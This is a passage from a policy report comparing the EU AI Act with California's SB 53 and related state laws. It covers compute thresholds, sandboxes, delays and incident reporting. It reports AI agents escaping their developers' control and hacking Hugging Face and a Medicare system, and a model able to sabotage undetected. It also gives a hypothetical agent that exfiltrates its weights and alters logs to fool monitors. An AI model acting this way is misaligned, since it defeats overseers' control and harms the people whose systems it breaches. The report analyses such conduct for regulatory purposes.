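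Much of the first design survived, including the four risk levels, the list of sensitive uses, the checks before sale and the regulatory sandboxes. But legislators dropped the idea that intended use alone could determine a company's duties. They also dropped the draft's definition of AI, which relied on a list of programming techniques. The Commission now supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities still supervise most other AI products.

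### How a model is classified

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion calculations a second, would reach that number in about 29 days.

Two versions of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, show how the rule works. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error. Meta published the figures needed:

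Larger version: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Smaller version: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

Both count as general-purpose models, because they can write text for many purposes and their training far exceeded the 10²³ calculations that the Commission uses as a guide. Only the larger one exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. Arab48 notes that publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties. But models already on the market in August 2025 have a transitional period, so Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 into compliance.

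The presumption doesn't cover the smaller version, but the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach. One sign of reach is use by at least 10,000 businesses in the EU. The Act applies a separate test to products. If a company built a CV-screening program on the smaller version, the program would be high-risk because of its use, and the company would have the duties in the original design.

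Counting calculations is practical because a developer can estimate the total before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. But the count is a crude measure of danger, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations, and a model can also perform better if it runs for longer on each answer. A low threshold covers harmless models, but a higher one, such as California's, which is ten times the EU's, may miss dangerous ones. The threshold makes sense as a trigger for closer examination, provided officials can change it.

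### Keeping the law up to date

The Commission can change the threshold, add other measures of ability and add to the list of high-risk uses without a new statute. Parliament and the Council each have three months to block such a change and can extend that by three more. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the amending law known as the Omnibus, restates the limits on these powers. The powers last five years from August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke them at any time.

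This is close to what Parson recommended for technologies that people do not yet understand. Technical staff can adjust the rules, while elected politicians keep a veto. But the Commission can add high-risk uses only in areas the Act already covers, such as education and employment. Banning a new practice or postponing a deadline requires another law.

Other details are in documents outside the Act. On 10 July 2025, the EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models, written by independent experts. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, with the last meant for the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code went beyond the law. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show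 in some other way that it does.

The code was about two months late and appeared only 23 days before the duties began. It has less legal force than a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. Following the code creates no such presumption. But experts could write the code in under a year, while standards usually take much longer.

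The Act also requires the Commission to consider each year whether the bans and the list of high-risk uses need changing, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. An annual review is reasonable for a list of uses, but it may be too slow for general-purpose models, which developers replace within months.

### Sandboxes and tests on the public

Regulatory sandboxes were meant to help officials learn about new products before companies sold them. Marcelin (2026) explains in *AI regulatory sandboxes* that every member state must set one up or join one, but companies take part voluntarily. A company agrees a plan with the national authority, which supervises the company for a limited time while it develops or tests its system. The authority can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. At the end, the authority writes a report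 that the company can use as evidence of compliance, but this does not replace the normal checks before sale.

The company remains liable for any damage the test does to other people, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, it will not face fines under the Act if it follows the authority's guidance. This division is sensible because it encourages a company to show officials its problems without leaving an injured person to bear the losses. The injured person still has to bring a claim under ordinary liability law, including the Product Liability Directive where that applies.

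A company can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. It needs an approved plan, trained staff to oversee the test and the informed consent of participants. The test can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, so an applicant wrongly rejected by recruitment software during a test, for example, must not stay rejected because of that mistake.

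The Omnibus extended this kind of testing to AI in medical devices and other regulated products. It also lets member states allow tests of AI in cars, aircraft and machinery under national rules. Those rules must include most of the same safeguards, but the European Parliament and Council's text omits the one about reversing decisions. The omission is understandable, since nobody can undo a car's failure to brake, but it removes the safeguard where mistakes are most likely to be irreversible. Consent would not fill the gap, because the Act requires it from participants in a test, and a pedestrian like Elaine Herzberg would probably not count as one.

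Very few sandboxes have opened. In August 2025 only Spain's was running, with 12 high-risk systems, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern that Marcelin cites. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. The count covers only 26 of the 27 members. There was still only one sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The website artificialintelligenceact.eu also describes Denmark's as operational, so the number may depend on whether one counts schemes set up for other purposes, such as advice on data protection. Germany's regulator simulated a sandbox in a pilot, according to Bundesnetzagentur's page *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

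By December 2025, Spain's AI agency had used its experience with the sandbox to publish useful guidelines for other companies, which is what Collingridge would have wanted from an early trial. But the dozen systems in the trial are too few to show whether sandboxes make products safer. Marcelin also warns that countries may give their authorities very different resources, and that companies might choose the least demanding sandbox.

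The best-known measurements come from Britain's financial sandbox. Companies that completed it received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and the regulator took 40% less time to authorise products. The regulator chose which companies could enter, so those it admitted may have been more promising from the start. Neither figure measures harm to customers.

Britain's medicines regulator has run a sandbox for AI medical devices, the AI Airlock, since 2024. It chose five products for the first round, including software that identifies high-risk lung patients and a tool that summarises radiology reports. Officials and companies used the trials to work out what evidence companies should provide about such products, such as how often a language model invents medical information. The findings could improve later rules, but a trial of five products cannot show whether the scheme prevents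 injuries or speeds up approval.

### Why the EU postponed its main duties

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to the Act, including a delay to these duties. The final amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
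|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| A sandbox for every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

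The official explanation is that standards bodies had not finished the standards, many governments had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Without the standards, companies would have had to prove that they met requirements whose technical meaning nobody had settled.

The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they were late. Parliament preferred fixed dates. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members wanted to give companies predictability and passed their version by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. A link to standards would have kept the duties from starting before companies knew how to meet them. But companies help write the standards, so some would have had a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates remove that incentive,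 although legislators may have to vote for another delay if the standards are late again.

The Omnibus made other changes that have little to do with missing standards. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as high-risk unless a failure would endanger people. It also softened the duty to train staff, so that companies must now support their employees' understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

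Other parts of the law became stricter. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose image generators if this use is foreseeable and the maker has not taken adequate precautions. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

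The Omnibus also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now also supervises most products that companies build on their own models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can inspect these companies' premises in the EU, demand access to their systems and make their promises legally binding.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's powers to evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

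The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions dealt with security, outside testing and how developers monitor models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, found the office very cooperative before August, but the requests showed that it now expected companies to be ready.

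The office soon faced a harder case in the breaches by AI agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases.

It is unclear whether those powers cover the Hugging Face attack. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt that the Act applies. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the Act as not applying during testing, but applying once the model escapes and affects the EU market.

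The official's view makes sense as policy, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the system behind it was on sale, but it is harder to find in the Act's text. The Act describes real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack anyone. The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had customers, than about the unreleased research model. It would still have to show that OpenAI had put Sol on the market in the EU, and the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

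The companies' reports have not given the Commission complete information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. A developer cannot report a breach it has not noticed, and in the Medicare case OpenAI did not notice the breach for 54 days.

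Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a possible next step, although some newspapers described these requests as an investigation. Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty over the incidents. The office relies on companies' reports but also has channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

### What compliance costs, and who has left

When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that the maker of an average high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study objected that the think tank had counted far too many systems as high-risk and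 ignored precautions that companies already took.

Both estimates were forecasts about a draft that later changed. Nobody can yet measure the full cost of complying with the high-risk rules, because they do not apply yet. Companies have spent money preparing, and the Omnibus acknowledges that the burden was heavier than expected but gives no figure. The postponement also imposed a cost on companies that had prepared for August 2026, because they paid earlier than competitors that had waited in the hope of a delay.

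Claims that the Act drove products out of Europe need similar care. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a model that could handle images, because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its main dispute was with privacy regulators over the use of Europeans' data for training. Apple delayed AI features in Europe that year and blamed a competition law. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was also about privacy. These cases show that European regulation as a whole can delay products, but they are poor evidence about the AI Act.

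In a July 2025 letter, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act's main duties for two years. Their complaint deserves some weight because they could not easily leave the European market. But they also stood to save money from a delay, so the letter is evidence of what they wanted and doesn't establish how much harm the law had done.

### Did the law come too early?

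Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models in a hurry, yet those duties started on time, while the high-risk rules they had been discussing since 2021 fell behind. This weakens the argument that the EU legislated too early, although people who make it can point to the missing rules for general-purpose models in 2021 and the missing standards in 2026.

The difference probably comes from what each set of rules required. A few dozen companies develop general-purpose models, one office supervises them, and a group of experts could write the code of practice. The high-risk rules cover many thousands of products and depend on standards bodies and authorities in 27 countries. If the EU had waited until 2026 to pass the Act, it would still have needed these bodies and authorities, and most of their work would have started later. The timetable was too ambitious, but that does not mean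 the EU should have waited to legislate.

The other reading is that the EU corrected the law as it should. It changed the dates before the duties could do much damage, in about eight months, which is quick for a European law. The new ban on sexual images also responded to a harm that had become much clearer since 2021. But the EU postponed its rules because the preparations were late, not because it had learned that recruitment software was safer than it had thought. NIH, by contrast, relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA after specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was harmless. Job applicants must now wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection and rely meanwhile on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data.

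The delay may also discourage companies from improving their products. The high-risk duties will generally not apply to a system already on the market by the new deadline unless its maker significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer can keep using an old recruitment program after that date, and the program's maker can keep selling new copies without meeting the duties, while a competitor that redesigns its program to make it fairer will have to meet them all.

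## California's frontier AI law: disclosure first, audits later

The EU set duties for AI companies before the bodies that would check compliance were ready. California has gone more slowly. It first required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and is now adding independent auditors. This order is partly accidental, because the governor had already rejected a bill that would have introduced nearly everything at once.

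### The bill Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training a model, they would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general.

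The April 2024 draft (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) would have gone further by creating a Frontier Model Division to review developers' annual certificates. Legislators dropped the division before the final vote.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that singling out the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a model, and he wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do.

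The complaint about size cannot have been decisive, because a year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. The new law mainly changed what companies above the threshold had to do. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether a developer had released too dangerous a model, when nobody agreed on how to measure the danger.

### Trust but verify

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gave their answer to the evidence dilemma, which was "trust but verify". Developers know most about their own models, so the state would trust them to design their own precautions. It would also require them to disclose those precautions, and would give officials and outsiders ways to check the disclosures. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel notes that the experts suggested a public register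 of AI incidents, similar to those for aviation and medicines.

This is a form of what Casper and colleagues call process regulation, meant to produce the evidence for any stricter rules that follow.

In July 2025, Wiener rebuilt another of his bills, SB 53, around these recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A version from that summer would have required outside auditors to check each year, starting in 2030, that developers followed their own safety plans. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted the delay to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

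SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires no audits and relies much more on trusting developers than on checking them. According to the committee's September 2025 analysis, other late changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually hurt someone, and let developers keep their assessments of internal risks from the public. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

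### What SB 53 requires

The full text of the law is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would take about 290 days to perform that many. Training the larger version of Llama 3.1, which the EU presumes to pose systemic risk, took far fewer. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

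| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review every year; publish important changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
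| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger |

The framework must cover ten topics, including which capability thresholds the developer uses, how it protects unreleased weights, when it brings in outside evaluators, and how it manages a model that gets around oversight inside the company. The last of these extends the law to internal deployment, which the release gates of 2026 did not cover.

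The law doesn't set a required level of safety for models. But once a large developer has published a framework, breaking it violates state law. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A company that had promised in its framework to pause training could therefore withdraw that promise, as Anthropic withdrew its own in February. It would risk a fine only if it broke the promise before withdrawing it.

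All this applies to "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

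The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and large developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

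Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises how few people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. "Illusion" is too strong, because an older state law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, including SB 53. But the narrow coverage still matters, because the older law helps less when a company does something dangerous but legal, and an ordinary engineer or a contractor may be the first to see an agent misbehave.

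Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. The smallest company in the "large" category takes in that much revenue in less than eighteen hours. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the fines do not apply to them.

### One incident, step by step

Suppose a large developer uses an AI agent to maintain its servers. On 1 March 2027, the agent copies the model's weights to a computer outside the company and alters the logs so that the company's monitors will miss the transfer. An engineer discovers this on 20 March.

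1. The company decides whether this is a critical safety incident. Nobody has been hurt, so the only category that fits is deception. The agent must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that secretly copies itself probably meets this description, but the company makes the first judgement.

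2. If the company decides that it does, it has until 4 April to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The nineteen days before the discovery don't count, so poor monitoring gives a company more time.

3. If the agent had also gained control of a hospital's ventilators, the company would have had to warn the police or another suitable authority by 21 March.

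4. The office reviews the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. It has no power under SB 53 to make the company switch the agent off. The report is exempt from California's public records law, so the incident would appear only in an anonymous annual summary.

5. If the company says nothing, the attorney general can sue, but he has to find out first. The engineer could tell him, with the special protection of SB 53 only if managing this kind of risk is part of the engineer's job.

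Suppose instead that the agent leaves the logs alone but breaks into another company's servers and takes private files, roughly as happened to Hugging Face. The developer doesn't have to report anything if nobody is injured and the damage is well below $1 billion.

### What the first year showed

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and faced its first major test that July, with the attack on Hugging Face. The attack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

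That is a fair reading of the statute, but the statute is badly designed for collecting evidence because it leaves out most near misses, the small failures that, according to Parson, warn of large ones. Under SB 53, a developer usually does not have to tell the state that an agent has escaped until there has been a death, an injury or a billion dollars of damage.

Much of what California now knows came through another channel, the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack and related incidents. According to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public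 information and redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The 80 incidents were also not necessarily all attacks like the one on Hugging Face. But the number suggests how much a developer can know about its own agents without having to report it. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

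CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state is suing for public nuisance and violation of its Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. The state seeks $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so it would take 400 violations to equal a single maximum fine under SB 53. But if a judge counted each misled customer as a separate violation, OpenAI could owe far more under the older law.

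Developers' published documents have been more informative than the incident reports. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when researchers pushed it to try. The law probably deserves little credit for such disclosures, because the leading companies published similar reports before they had to, as the legislature acknowledged in SB 53. The law instead stops companies from quietly giving up the practice.

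In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026), writing with Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and eleven others, says California must still decide which companies SB 53 should cover, how much detail a framework needs and which incident reports deserve attention first. They regard the law as a first step that others should follow, and they want the state to strengthen independent testing, make sure it hears about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

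California's emergency office must publish the first official figures in January 2027, in what will become an annual summary of incidents. A low number would be poor evidence of safety, since so few events qualify. By then, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must also advise on whether to change the thresholds. The department can only make recommendations, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. California's elected legislators therefore keep more control, but the thresholds take longer to correct.

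OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked in August for one such correction. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal to require that models be monitored, while they are being trained and tested, for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare breach.

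### Bringing in the auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that began to supply the missing verification. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety and compliance. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. The laws mainly create the conditions for audits, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are compulsory. Newsom's office was still presenting mandatory outside oversight as a new proposal two months later.

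Other states have built on SB 53. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates a state office to oversee the largest developers. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

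| Law | Date | What it adds | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and model reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life or safety is in imminent danger |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | A framework for independent verifiers and a register of auditors | None added |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and a state oversight office | Within 72 hours |
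| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | An annual independent audit of compliance | Required |

Starting with disclosure makes practical sense because a published framework gives auditors a list of promises to compare with the company's conduct. Delaying audits also gives audit firms time to hire people who understand frontier models.

However, an audit of compliance can confirm that a company follows its framework perfectly even if the framework is weak. The auditor's independence is also a concern, because somebody has to pay for the audit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. GPT-2's outside partners faced the same difficulty in 2019.

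In September, Newsom set up a panel of four experts through an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the panel's November recommendations. The state would license auditors and could revoke their licences if they lost their independence. It might also assign auditors to companies, so that no auditor depended on a developer for its next contract. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, and the whistleblower rules would cover contractors and former employees.

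According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than each company, would set minimum safety standards. Outside testing would continue through training, development and release. Auditors could then find that a company's framework was itself inadequate, which compliance audits don't allow. But officials would have to define what counts as safe enough, a problem the first law avoided.

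None of this is law. Legislators were due back in Sacramento on 7 December, and a new governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any bill they pass.

### Is disclosure too weak?

The obvious complaint about SB 53 is that it gives the state no power to stop a dangerous model, even after the state learns about it. California's DMV could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road as soon as it learned what had happened. The Office of Emergency Services has no such power over an AI agent, and a $1 million fine will not deter a company that spends billions on training.

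Supporters of California's law see its narrow focus on disclosure as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares California, New York and Illinois and similarly concludes that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

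A power to stop models would have done little for Hugging Face in July, because the attack lasted about three days and no official knew about it in time to intervene. In May, though, OpenAI staff had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission. An official who received a report then and had the power to order the company to contain its tests might have prevented the attack. The state cannot use such a power without early information, which SB 53 did not provide. Bailey and the Reason Foundation are right about where to start, but their argument requires a law that collects evidence of risks before they turn into disasters.

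The November panel's proposal would also give officials the power to order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the mildest measure that removed the danger and lift the order once it had passed. Afterwards, the emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

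These limits would make such an order easier to challenge than the unexplained one the Commerce Department issued to Anthropic in June. The difficult cases would depend on how "serious risk" is interpreted, because AI agents already slip out of their developers' control fairly often without causing a catastrophe. The power would also not cover copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

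Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws do not expect legislation to be enough. In September they asked the leading companies to agree on a common pace of development and have outsiders verify that everyone kept to it, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

### Do the state laws conflict?

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas has called a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic" (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*). He fears that fifty sets of rules would divide the American market and help China.

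The frontier laws give him little support so far. California, New York and Illinois all require safety frameworks and incident reports, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, obtained changes to the RAISE Act that brought it closer to SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours can usually meet California's deadline with the same work. Different forms and definitions cost money, but they affect only companies with very large computing budgets.

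Audits could cause more trouble. If Illinois and California adopt different standards for the same model, a company may have to pay for two audits, and a precaution that satisfies one auditor may not satisfy the other. A shutdown order from California would probably also affect customers in every other state, who had no vote in choosing the officials who issued it.

California has tried to limit the duplication. SB 53 prevents cities and counties in the state from making new rules about catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so they could not do what Cambridge did with recombinant DNA. SB 53 also lets the state's emergency office accept incident reports made under a federal law that is at least as strict, though no such law exists yet.

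### Who shapes the rules

Critics accuse large developers of weakening these laws, but also of welcoming strict rules because they keep out competitors. The two accusations are hard to reconcile. The late amendments to SB 53 are good evidence for the first, because nearly all of them eased the burden on developers. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, published in the commentator's newsletter AI Central, makes the second accusation in arguing against compulsory audits and embedded evaluators. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz likewise warned in 2025 that SB 53 could concentrate the market further.

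The second charge does not fit SB 53 well. The law's heavier duties start at $500 million of revenue, and a new company is unlikely to spend enough on computing to become a frontier developer. The charge could become more serious if states lowered those thresholds or extended audits to all developers. AI Central also objects that the proposed remedies ignore how companies isolate and monitor their tests. OpenAI's request in August addressed isolation and monitoring, although the company had already been embarrassed by then and was asking for its competitors to carry the same burden.

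People also move between the companies and the institutions that advise on regulating them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind the 2025 report and helped write the Carnegie study, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie study, has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of the study's authors, has joined California's emergency office. Some movement is unavoidable because few people understand both frontier models and public policy. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was dishonest, but they make it more important for states to pay for their own expertise.

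### Anthropic's bill and the question of pre-emption

Anthropic has commented on other people's AI bills and has now drafted its own. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises an early draft that the company shared privately with members of Congress. The draft follows a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. It would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would include a well-funded new laboratory that has no products, which SB 53's revenue test can miss.

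The draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would review them regularly and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. In these respects the draft is stronger than SB 53.

The draft would give the government much less power to stop a model than California's panel proposed. The government could block a model only if it threatened a near-term disaster on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

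| | California panel's proposal | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | State officials | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| When the model stops | At once, with a court challenge afterwards | After the judge agrees |
| Cost of a mistake | A harmless model goes offline for a while | A dangerous model keeps running for a while |

Anthropic has an obvious reason to prefer that a judge decide, because in June the Commerce Department forced its two best models offline based on evidence the company never saw in writing. Under the draft, officials would have had to produce that evidence in court. But an AI agent can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare their arguments, so the arrangement would need at least an emergency hearing within hours. The threshold also excludes events on the scale of those in 2026. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading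 laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths.

The draft would override, or pre-empt, some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Companies would have one set of rules, and people in states without any AI law would gain some protection. But states could no longer correct each other's mistakes as easily. Within seven months, California found a serious gap in its definition of an incident, and a similar gap in a national law would remain until Congress amended it. A federal minimum that left states free to go further would avoid most of this danger, though companies would lose some of the uniformity they want.

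Congress has neither blocked state AI laws nor replaced them with a federal one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Bipartisan proposals in Congress would require audits, incident reports and ways to shut dangerous systems down, but none has passed, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January. If Congress adopts a law like Anthropic's draft before 2028, the audits in Illinois may never begin.

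## Britain and Australia: designing a regulator for frontier AI

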